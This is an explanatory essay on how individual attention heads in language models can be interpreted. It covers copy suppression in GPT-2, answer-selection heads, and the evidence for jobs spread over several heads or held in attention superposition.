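On the indirect-object sentences, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, which is why Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to explain what it does on all the kinds of text GPT-2 was trained on. They argue that its main job has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
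2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love", because the prediction of "love" in the residual stream produces a query that matches the key at "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same thing happens in a passage that begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, the head suppresses it, and the correct word is "passwords".

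McDougall and colleagues checked the description on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, the repeated token was among the model's ten leading predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They read the model's predictions partway through with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream by the model's final matrix, skipping the remaining layers.

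They also tested the second and third steps on the head's weights. Let $e_t$ be the vector for token $t$ after the first MLP layer, and let $u_s$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token $s$. If the head attends to $t$, its effect on the logit of $s$ is proportional to

$$u_s^\top W_{OV}\, e_t .$$

Copy suppression requires this number to be strongly negative when $s$ and $t$ are the same token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

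For attention, the corresponding number is $u_s^\top W_{QK}\, e_t$, the score when the model is predicting $s$ and an earlier position holds $t$. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the key that best matched a predicted token was that token's own key. The match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from a token that was present rather than predicted. They needed this comparison because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to compute logits, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might also do well on the first test.

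### The share of the head's effect

In the last test, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. The head's output at position $i$ is a sum of contributions $r_j = A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ from the positions it attends to. From each one they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token $t$ at position $j$,

$$r_j \;\rightarrow\; \min\!\left(0,\; r_j \cdot \hat{u}_t\right)\hat{u}_t ,$$

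where $\hat{u}_t$ is $u_t$ scaled to length one. They kept these parts only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the contributions from all other positions with averages.

They compared this partial ablation with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $D_\text{partial}$ and $D_\text{full}$ are the average divergences from the intact model, the share explained is

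$$1 - \frac{D_\text{partial}}{D_\text{full}} .$$

Over OpenWebText, this came to 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

Few heads in a language model trained on ordinary text have been tested this thoroughly. The researchers derived the rule partly from the weights, checked it on text they hadn't chosen to suit it, and measured how much it leaves out.

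### What the number hides

The 76.9% figure depends on the choice of measure. Using the average change in loss instead gives 82%, but the head makes almost as many predictions worse as better, so errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. When McDougall and colleagues counted the size of each change regardless of direction, copy suppression explained only 45%. The same partial ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 scored highest. A score of 50% would therefore be weak evidence that a head is a copy suppressor.

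A more serious limitation is that the partial ablation uses the head's real attention weights. It discards some positions but doesn't predict how much attention the remaining ones receive. This part of the ablation was very mild, preserving 95.2% of the effect by itself.

McDougall and colleagues report a stricter version in an appendix. They recalculated the head's attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the residual stream pointed towards predicting that token, and left the head's output unchanged. This preserved 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% when they also allowed for related words and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, to scale and shift its attention score.

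They write that the shortfall "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". In 39 of the 57 worst cases, however, the head attended most to a capitalised word, and they suspect that it was suppressing copies there too but their formula had failed to detect the prediction. Some of what determines the head's attention lies outside the direction for the predicted token, and they don't know what it represents.

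The rule about which tokens the head suppresses is also slightly too narrow. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In those cases, the most suppressed token was usually a closely related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The researchers suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression. They also do not establish when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly.

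### The negative name mover explained

Even with these gaps, copy suppression explains the puzzling role of head 10.7 in the indirect-object circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name movers raise the logit of "Mary". Because "Mary" also appears earlier in the sentence, head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to head 10.7 with the name movers' outputs from sentences without a repeated name, and the head then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".

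"Negative name mover" describes this behaviour accurately but suggests that the head has something to do with names. It also makes the head look harmful, because the copied name is the right answer in every one of these sentences. On ordinary text a copied word is often wrong, and suppressing it helps. (If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress, which is one source of self-repair.)

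Olsson and colleagues had found other heads that seemed to do the reverse of induction. On repeated sequences, these heads lower the logit of the token that followed the current one last time. Head 10.7 also does this, and it ranked first among the heads tested both for this behaviour and for suppressing the indirect object. The two labels, which came from two artificial tasks, therefore describe one rule that researchers could not have found from either task alone.

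### Evidence from other tasks and models

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found the same two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, on questions about countries. Both mainly suppressed the country named in the prompt and had little effect on the answer. Copy suppression predicts this, since the prompt contains the country but not the answer.

Larger models fit the account less well. The revised version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) included Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both had copy-suppression heads, but these were weaker, perhaps because models with more heads spread the job over more of them. On the indirect-object task, the heads did not divide clearly into those that raise the right name's score and those that lower it.

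Nobody knows for certain why such heads form. One theory is that they correct overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small underconfident overall. Another theory is that they correct crude copying by heads that formed earlier in training.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides some support for the second theory. Early in training, Pythia-160M chose the correct name in indirect-object sentences only 32% of the time, usually picking the repeated name instead. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, but the head that suppresses it in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Giving this head its final weights, with the rest of the early model unchanged, greatly improved the model's performance. Across three Pythia models, such transplants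 recovered 35 to 68% of the total gain in logit difference by the end of training.

Correcting an earlier head can't explain every case of suppression, however. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and so can't read its output. Suppression in these models seems to make small adjustments to what the copying head does. None of these studies repeats the 76.9% measurement, so the most complete account of a single head still relies on one group's tests of one small model.

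### The answer-selection head

Head 10.7 was a favourable case because its job can be stated in terms of tokens. Heads in the middle layers of large models often work on more abstract properties of the text. One such head helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had found similar heads in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. At the end of a multiple-choice question, these "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected that the heads' queries and keys encode an item's place in a list, such as "the second option". This explanation worked fairly well for options labelled A to D, but accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters.

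Kamath and colleagues traced a head's attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku to features. When the model is asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, a "correct answer" feature is active at "1945", and the head's query contains a feature indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Together, these features raise the attention score, and the head copies the option's label. To check this, they weakened the "correct answer" feature at the right option and strengthened it at a wrong one.

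Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls a head an "answer-selection head" if selecting answers is at least one of its mechanisms, so the name may not describe everything the head does. When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text, none of the examples where the head they studied was most active were multiple-choice questions. Those examples included a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

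In each case examined, the head took content from a position the model had marked as relevant and copied it to a position where the model was about to use it. The features were different every time. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Principal component analysis had separated the three jobs of the line-width head, but for this head it showed a single cloud with no clusters.

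The best evidence that the head has a single job comes from its weights. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up pointing in a similar direction. The features they found also represented relevant content, but in other contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them to similar directions. The same was true of the queries.

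The description "finds relevant content" is too vague to be proven wrong, because almost anything a head attends to can seem relevant afterwards. With an exact description, a researcher could mark the relevant positions in a new text before checking where the head attends. Luger and colleagues concede that they have no description this precise and have examined only a handful of examples in detail.

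### The same-set suppression head

For another mid-layer head in the same model, Luger and colleagues did find a rule they could test. The head attends mostly between tokens for places, and sometimes for people and sports teams. It does not simply link related items, because in a text about basketball it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net.

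The researchers therefore wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. In one, the head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", though only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and placed them all in the same country, though one was foreign. In 98% of these, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

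To investigate how this happens, Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to compute a query for each country and a key for each city. They subtracted the averages and measured cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a positive similarity, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship. The head seems to reduce attention to matching cities rather than directly increase it to foreign ones. Because attention weights must sum to one, the foreign city's share rises as a result.

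The rule gets 98% of constructed sentences right, but it works much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples aren't about places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

One example shows part of the reason. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about the two tokens explains this. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of features, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" paired with a Zambia feature at "a".

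To test this explanation, they changed the country in the passage. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 with "Ivory Coast" to 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The results support the idea that the head suppresses attention between items from the same set, but that idea doesn't explain why attention to "a" was also far lower with most of the other countries than with Ivory Coast.

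The Zambia feature had reached "a" through a head in an earlier layer. That head attends from "a" to the earlier word "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambia features into the stream at "a". The same-set suppression head then reads them as part of its key. This is K-composition, the kind of connection that induction heads also depend on.

The attention pattern would have looked like noise to anyone who read it as a relation between the words "Ivory" and "a". By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position can hold information from anywhere earlier in the text, so labels based on lists of the most-attended tokens, as many early labels were, are less reliable for heads there than for heads in the first few layers.

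### Why one job can need many dimensions

Even if a head has only one job, there may be no short way to write down how its weights do it. A single feature is easier to describe because it has one direction, and a researcher can summarise it by saying when it is active. A head compares two positions in many directions at once. In GPT-2 small, one can write its QK circuit as a sum of up to 64 simple pieces, which gives the score (before scaling) as

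$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r \,(a_r \cdot x_i)(b_r \cdot x_j).$$

Each $a_r$ is a direction at the current position, each $b_r$ is a direction at the earlier one, and $\sigma_r$ weights the pair. The number of pairs needed is the rank of the matrix. A rank-one head would be easy to describe, because it would attend from positions with one property to positions with another.

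Many useful jobs need more than one rank-one piece. Suppose a head should give a score of 1 when two names match and 0 when they differ. With a single piece, the score for names $s$ and $t$ is a product $p_s q_t$. For "Mary" to match "Mary" and "John" to match "John", $p_\text{Mary}$, $q_\text{Mary}$, $p_\text{John}$ and $q_\text{John}$ must all be nonzero. But then $p_\text{Mary}\, q_\text{John}$ is nonzero too, so "Mary" also gets a nonzero score with "John". Exact matching among $n$ independent names needs $n$ pieces. A head can use fewer pieces if approximate scores are good enough, but "attends to the same name" is still one job spread over many dimensions.

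In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" and predicts "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary". Two comparisons raise the attention to the earlier "Sue". One pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other pairs the name of an aunt or uncle with another such name. Features from one comparison hardly interact with features from the other, so this part of the score has a rank of at least two. Kamath and colleagues call even this description "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other comparisons contribute.

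A high-rank matrix can sometimes be described briefly. Copy suppression affects tens of thousands of tokens, but the same rule holds for most of them, so one sentence can describe a large matrix. For the answer-selection head, nobody has found a rule for which features count as relevant. Without one, a researcher can only list pairs of features, and the list could be very long.

Narrow prompts can also make a head look simpler than it is. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries, keys and values of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions each without losing performance on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Three dimensions are enough to keep four options equally far apart, so the small number may partly reflect the four-option format. Luger and colleagues hope that most attention jobs need only two to six dimensions, a manageable number, but they say some may need nearly as many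 as a whole head has. Nobody has yet fully worked out a job of that kind.

### Short labels and exact descriptions

One way to get an exact description is to write it as a computer program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model examine each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and write a short Python program to reproduce them from the text alone. They scored each program on new stories by its overlap with the real pattern $A$. If the program predicts the pattern $\hat{A}$, the overlap is

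$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})} .$$

With the best program for each head, the reported average overlap is 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. An overlap of 69% means about 18% of the attention is in the wrong place.

These averages somewhat overstate how well the programs describe heads. Many of the best fits are simple rules such as attending to the first token, and a substantial fraction of heads score below 60%. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting quarter of TinyLlama's heads with programs, the model performed about as well as it did when they zeroed those heads. The programs also predict only where a head attends, so what it copies would need a separate description.

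For heads with more complicated behaviour, more accurate descriptions have generally been longer. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, for example, the familiar rule recovered only 35% of the heads' effect on the loss, and the more accurate versions were too long to serve as labels.

The stricter test of head 10.7 had the same problem. A formula for the head's attention based on the short label "suppresses copies" preserved only 25% of the effect. Raising this to 61% required fitting two numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 in total. The head has 196,608 weights, so the improved description of its attention used about half as many numbers as the head.

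## Computations spread over several heads

Even an exact description of head 10.7 would cover only what that head does alone. A layer adds its heads' outputs, and the sum can favour a token that no single head favours. Researchers have proved that some tasks need more than one head, and have built small models that fit several jobs into a smaller number of heads. There is good evidence that real language models spread single jobs over many heads, but nobody has yet shown a clear case of a large model fitting several jobs into fewer heads.

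### Three outputs from two heads

Suppose the token A appears early in a text, and the next token should be D after X, E after Y and F after Z. As with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a single head copies the same information from A whether the current token is X, Y or Z. Its attention weight can't change which token that information favours most.

Two heads can produce all three answers. When head 1 attends fully to A, it adds 1 to the logit of D, −1 to the logit of E and 0.6 to the logit of F. When head 2 attends fully to A, it adds −1, 1 and 0.6 to the same logits. A head that isn't attending to A attends to the first token of the text and adds nothing.

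| Destination | Heads attending to A | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | head 1 | **1** | −1 | 0.6 |
| Y | head 2 | −1 | **1** | 0.6 |
| Z | both | 0 | 0 | **1.2** |

F is the second choice of both heads. It wins when they attend to A together, because their effects on D and E cancel.

Anyone who studied head 1 alone would probably call it the "D head". That label works at X. At Z the head attends just as strongly to A and favours D, but the right answer is F, so this would look like a mistake. Ablation wouldn't clear this up. Removing head 2 makes the model output D at Z, and removing head 1 makes it output E. The experimenter would learn that F depends on both heads, although neither head's output favours F.

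The same two heads can produce a fourth output, token G, if head 1 adds 0.95 to its logit and head 2 adds 0.1. A new destination W attends to A fully with head 1 and half as strongly with head 2. The logits at W are then 0.5 for D, −0.5 for E, 0.9 for F and 1.0 for G, so G has the highest logit. The other three answers are still correct, but at X the lead of D over its nearest rival has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05. If head 2 accidentally puts 5% of its attention on A at X, G overtakes D. Making all the outputs larger wouldn't help, because the error would grow in proportion. Packing more functions into the same heads therefore reduces accuracy unless the attention weights are very precise.

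### What a single head cannot compute

A single head is similarly limited on a more familiar task, exclusive or (XOR), in which the model has to detect whether two input tokens, each 0 or 1, differ. Suppose a head's value is 0 for the token 0 and 1 for the token 1. Because the head outputs a weighted average of these values, it gives 0 when both tokens are 0, 1 when both are 1, and something in between when they differ. Any later part of the model that reads this output linearly also gets an in-between result for pairs that differ, so it can't score them above both of the matching pairs.

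Suppose one head weights the token 1 nine times as heavily as the token 0. A second head weights 0 nine times as heavily as 1 and writes its result with a minus sign.

| Tokens | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of each | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first head roughly computes whether at least one token is 1, and the second whether both are. Their sum is high only when the tokens differ.

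Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, credit the two-token argument to Viswanathan and extend it. With a linear readout, XOR over $n$ tokens needs at least $n$ heads, however many dimensions each head has. They also consider the task of finding the smallest and largest numbers in a list. One small head is enough to find either number. To find both, a single head needs exponentially more dimensions or numerical precision, whereas two small heads are enough.

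These limits depend on the readout being linear. A nonlinear function could pick out the middle value of a single head's output to compute XOR, and real transformers have MLP layers that apply nonlinear functions. The proofs show why a model might split a computation between heads, but not that any particular model does.

Attention weights also can't be negative. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines small one-layer transformers trained on sequences from a hidden random process. For some of these processes, the ideal effect of an earlier token oscillates with distance, so the token may count in favour of a prediction at one distance and against it at the next. In these models, a head's attention weights depend mainly on distance and its value for a given token has a fixed sign. One head therefore can't produce the oscillation,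 but several heads with opposing values can if they attend to different distances.

### Toy models of attention superposition

In May 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan at Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. A skip-trigram, written [A] … [B] → [C], means that C tends to follow B if A appeared somewhere earlier. They chose skip-trigrams with the same A but different B and C, as in the example with D, E and F. They call these patterns OV-incoherent because the output depends on the destination token B, which the OV circuit cannot access.

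When the data contained more of these patterns than the model had heads, the model spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers took this as a reason to be cautious about studying one head in isolation, but they had not yet worked out the algorithm behind the spreading.

Two months later, Anthropic researchers explained a simpler model with two heads. Suppose 4 should follow 1, and 5 should follow 2, but only if 0 appeared earlier. The first head attends to the current token and raises the logit of its usual successor, so at 1 it raises the logit of 4 whether or not there was a 0. If there was a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel. Together the heads carry out an if-then rule, and this works without errors for a large number of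 skip-trigrams.

Trained models didn't divide the work quite so neatly, since each head took some of the skip-trigrams. But in the solution, the heads also attend to the destination, which avoids the limit on what a head can copy from the source. Each head can also be described briefly and accurately. The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that their example was attention superposition.

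Other researchers then built an "OV-coherent" toy model, in which the destination is always the same token and each pair of earlier tokens, which are numbers from 1 to 4, has its own answer. The model's two heads each learned a strict order of preference. The first attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the second uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if the text had contained one, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4, but not with 2. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. A model with a single head of at least four dimensions could also solve this task, so the task didn't force the model to use more than one head.

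The toy model that most resembles ordinary feature superposition came from Anthropic in January 2024. The researchers randomly generated five attention patterns and five OV circuits, as if there were five true heads, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with only two. The model learned one set of mixing weights and used it to combine both the patterns and the OV circuits. A plot of these weights showed the five functions arranged much like features that share too few dimensions. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse, with most entries at zero, but the superposition mostly disappeared when they were dense.

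That model is given its attention patterns instead of computing them, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer could or would learn queries and keys that produce the mixtures. Luger and colleagues have a broader objection, which they also apply to Anthropic's own work. The toy models produce forms of attention superposition, but it isn't clear that any of these forms occur in real heads.

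### Distributed or in superposition

A job is distributed if several heads carry it out together. Attention superposition is a stronger claim. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reserve the term for cases where a layer performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. The two heads that compute XOR share one job, so that job is distributed but not in superposition. The heads that produce D, E and F do meet the definition. (Backup heads, which duplicate a job in case another head fails, are a different matter again.)

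In the sentence-labelling circuit that Gao and Gao traced in a real model, the work is spread over about ninety readers, the later heads that copy the labels. The reason it needs so many surprised them. One reader's attention pattern already separates the two classes, but its output is too weak. No reader adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's logit, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them.

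The writer heads, which first record each sentence's class, are also spread out. No single one carries more than 5% of the effect, while the top twenty together carry 64 to 92%. Ablating six of the writers that Gao and Gao had named did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Yet for a given task, the writers all contribute to a single direction in the residual stream, which is the same for both labels. That direction is quite simple to describe, even though a list of the heads that write it would be long and fairly arbitrary.

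Amplifying a few of the readers didn't make up for the loss of the rest, so weak output can't be the whole explanation. The readers must differ in some way that matters. Still, each does something that makes sense on its own, so nothing in this circuit requires superposition.

### Multi-token transcoders

Researchers looking for attention superposition in a language model need a method that lets a function use several heads but doesn't force it to. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, April 2025) describes one, the multi-token transcoder. An ordinary transcoder is a network that learns to predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input, using only a few active features at a time. The multi-token version also moves features between positions.

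It works in three steps. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position $j$ and computes how active each feature $f$ is there, written $s_f(j)$. The transcoder then moves these activations with a mixture of the real attention patterns, so that the amount arriving at position $i$ is

$$z_f(i) = \sum_h \ell_{f,h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, s_f(j).$$

Here $A^h$ is the pattern of head $h$, and $\ell_{f,h}$ is a learned number that measures how much feature $f$ uses that head. A decoder then predicts the layer's output at $i$ from the activations there. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive.

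Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, which suggests that the mixtures of heads reflect something real about the model.

Because the numbers $\ell_{f,h}$ can be negative, a feature can also have an attention pattern that no single head could produce. One common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues aren't sure what these features do, but suggest they might detect changes from one token to the next, like edge detectors for images.

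To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and more of them attended between tokens with no obvious connection. The researchers call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and present all these results as preliminary.

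"Moderate" seems about right. The one-head transcoder is a restricted form of the unrestricted one, so one would expect it to do somewhat worse on any model. The size of the gap is more informative, but spreading the same information over several heads could produce much of it. If ten heads each carry a weak copy, like Gao and Gao's readers, the unrestricted transcoder can represent their joint output with one feature, while the restricted one needs up to ten. The comparison is therefore good evidence that single heads are the wrong units for many features, but weaker evidence that the heads carry more functions than there are heads.

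The method also takes the attention patterns from the model as they are, so it can't explain why any head attends where it does.

### Features spread across layers

A multi-token transcoder covers one layer, but heads in different layers also add to the same residual stream. To test whether features span layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of heads in the same 18-layer model. They chose layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, and trained one autoencoder on each layer and a third on both together.

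The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the separate autoencoders for the two layers combined to reach the same error. If the layers had held unrelated information, it would have needed just as many. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention features can span layers.

The result could have a fairly simple cause, though. Suppose a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 10 both detect that a word is a place name. Separate autoencoders would need one feature each for this, while a joint autoencoder would need only one in total. That would halve the count even if the two heads used the information for different purposes. The smaller count shows that the contents of the two layers are closely related, but testing whether the layers also work together would require intervening on both.

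### One previous-token behaviour in several heads

The most direct evidence that heads in a real language model can share a job comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a small model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They decomposed the model's weights rather than its activations, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

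The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where piece $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There are many ways to split a matrix like this, so training has to select a useful one. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given token. A second network learns to predict which ones do matter.

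The hardest requirement is that pieces supposedly irrelevant to a token can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination that does the most damage. This rules out solutions that merely appear to meet the requirement, such as two pieces that seem unimportant only because their effects cancel when both are removed.

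Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position. When they removed random amounts of the unimportant pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training.

A transformer layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one large matrix, and the keys likewise. A single piece can therefore extend over several heads. For a head $h$, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

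$$\sum_{c,d} (a_c \cdot x_i)(b_d \cdot x_j)\, S^h_{cd}(i-j),$$

where $a_c$ is the direction that query piece $c$ reads, $b_d$ is the direction that key piece $d$ reads, and $S^h_{cd}$ is the strength of their interaction in head $h$. That strength depends on the distance $i-j$ because the model encodes positions by rotating its queries and keys. The first two factors are the same for every head, so one pair of pieces can raise attention in several heads at once.

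In the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from zero), head L1H1 looks like a previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend quite strongly to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one pair, query piece 316 and key piece 329. Both matter on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8% of them), so the pair's effect depends mostly on the distance between tokens. The effect is strongest for the most recent tokens and weak or negative further back. The same is true in most of the layer's heads, with L1H4 as the exception.

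To test this, they ablated the query pieces one at a time and measured how the average attention changed. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them. Removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect. Piece 316 also interacts with other key pieces, so this test alone doesn't show that the pair is responsible. They therefore removed only the pair's contribution to the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens collapsed in the same heads.

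The heads don't appear to be simple duplicates. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what each OV circuit reads and writes, and found that the parts of the residual stream the heads read overlap about as much as random parts would, or slightly less. They suggest that the layer spreads the job because several heads can carry more information from the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak because the overlaps were all close to the random level.

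If that is right, calling L1H1 "the previous-token head" of its layer singles out the most visible member of a group. Ablating L1H1 would remove only part of what the layer copies from the previous token.

L1H1 doesn't do only this job either. Query piece 316 also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words, and this pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The pair operates in almost every head, at short range in some and at long range in L1H4. In a third behaviour, another query piece directs attention from a verb such as "is" or "seems" back to "it" or "there". This happens almost entirely in L1H3, with a little in L1H5. A single layer can therefore contain some behaviours that fit a role label and others that don't.

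The ablation tests measure attention, so they don't by themselves show how much the model's predictions depend on the computation being spread over several heads. The decomposition is also less robust than its name suggests. With 20 steps of search, the adversary could shift the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 320 steps, it could shift them by 40.2, which effectively destroys them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they expect a better decomposition is possible.

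### Known computations and unreadable heads

In a language model, a head that makes no sense might share one job with other heads or do several jobs itself, or the analyst might have missed the right description. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody knows the correct computation in advance. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which theory gives the exact computation.

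Several hidden processes, called factors, generate each sequence together. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the state of every factor and update those estimates as new tokens arrive. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reported that transformers trained on such data represent each factor in its own part of the residual stream. These parts overlapped almost completely at the start of training and were perpendicular by the end, even with five factors in a chain where each one depended on all those above it.

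The ICML study found that the heads don't have to divide up by factor. The theory fixes only the total that all the heads add to a factor's part of the stream, so they can share the work in many ways. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on the same factor, and some contributed to several factors at once. Which of these happened depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the mathematical properties of the process that generated the data.

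Individual heads' attention patterns can be misleading because heads with different patterns can have the same combined effect. Suppose that, for one factor, each head's OV circuit multiplies what it copies by a fixed number. In one model, two heads attend to a position with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and their multipliers are 2 and −1, so the position's total effect is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.7$. In another model, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6 and both multipliers are 1, so the total effect is also 0.7.

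The study introduces effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with the OV circuits to recover this kind of total. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when the total matched the theoretical prediction precisely. To use the method, researchers must know which part of the residual stream belongs to which factor, and in a language model that is usually one of the things they are trying to find out.

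This is the clearest demonstration that an unreadable head can belong to an orderly computation. It also makes polysemantic heads harder to interpret. Each factor needs several heads to work properly, so a head that contributes to three factors may look as if it does three jobs when it does only part of each.

### What would confirm attention superposition

*Progress on Attention* reported "significant evidence of attention superposition", but a year later, in May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence is statistical. On average, features fit an 18-layer model better if they can use several heads, but nobody has taken one such feature in a large model and worked out what the heads do together.

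Luger and colleagues would like to see research that starts with a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide when to break a line don't qualify because, although they jointly carry out a complicated behaviour, each is interpretable on its own.

They would also welcome an attention version of a known feature for Hebrew text, which researchers had found in the weak activations of many neurons. In the attention version, many heads would do a job together through weak attention, though each seems to do something else when it attends strongly. Role labels would handle this case especially badly because people usually name a head after its strongest examples. Every head involved could have an accurate label, and none of the labels would include the shared job.

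The previous-token result doesn't meet this standard, because L1H1 is easy to interpret by itself. Gao and Gao's reader heads are also easy to interpret individually, so they don't meet it either. Some heads in the factored-process models do look meaningless alone, but those models aren't language models.

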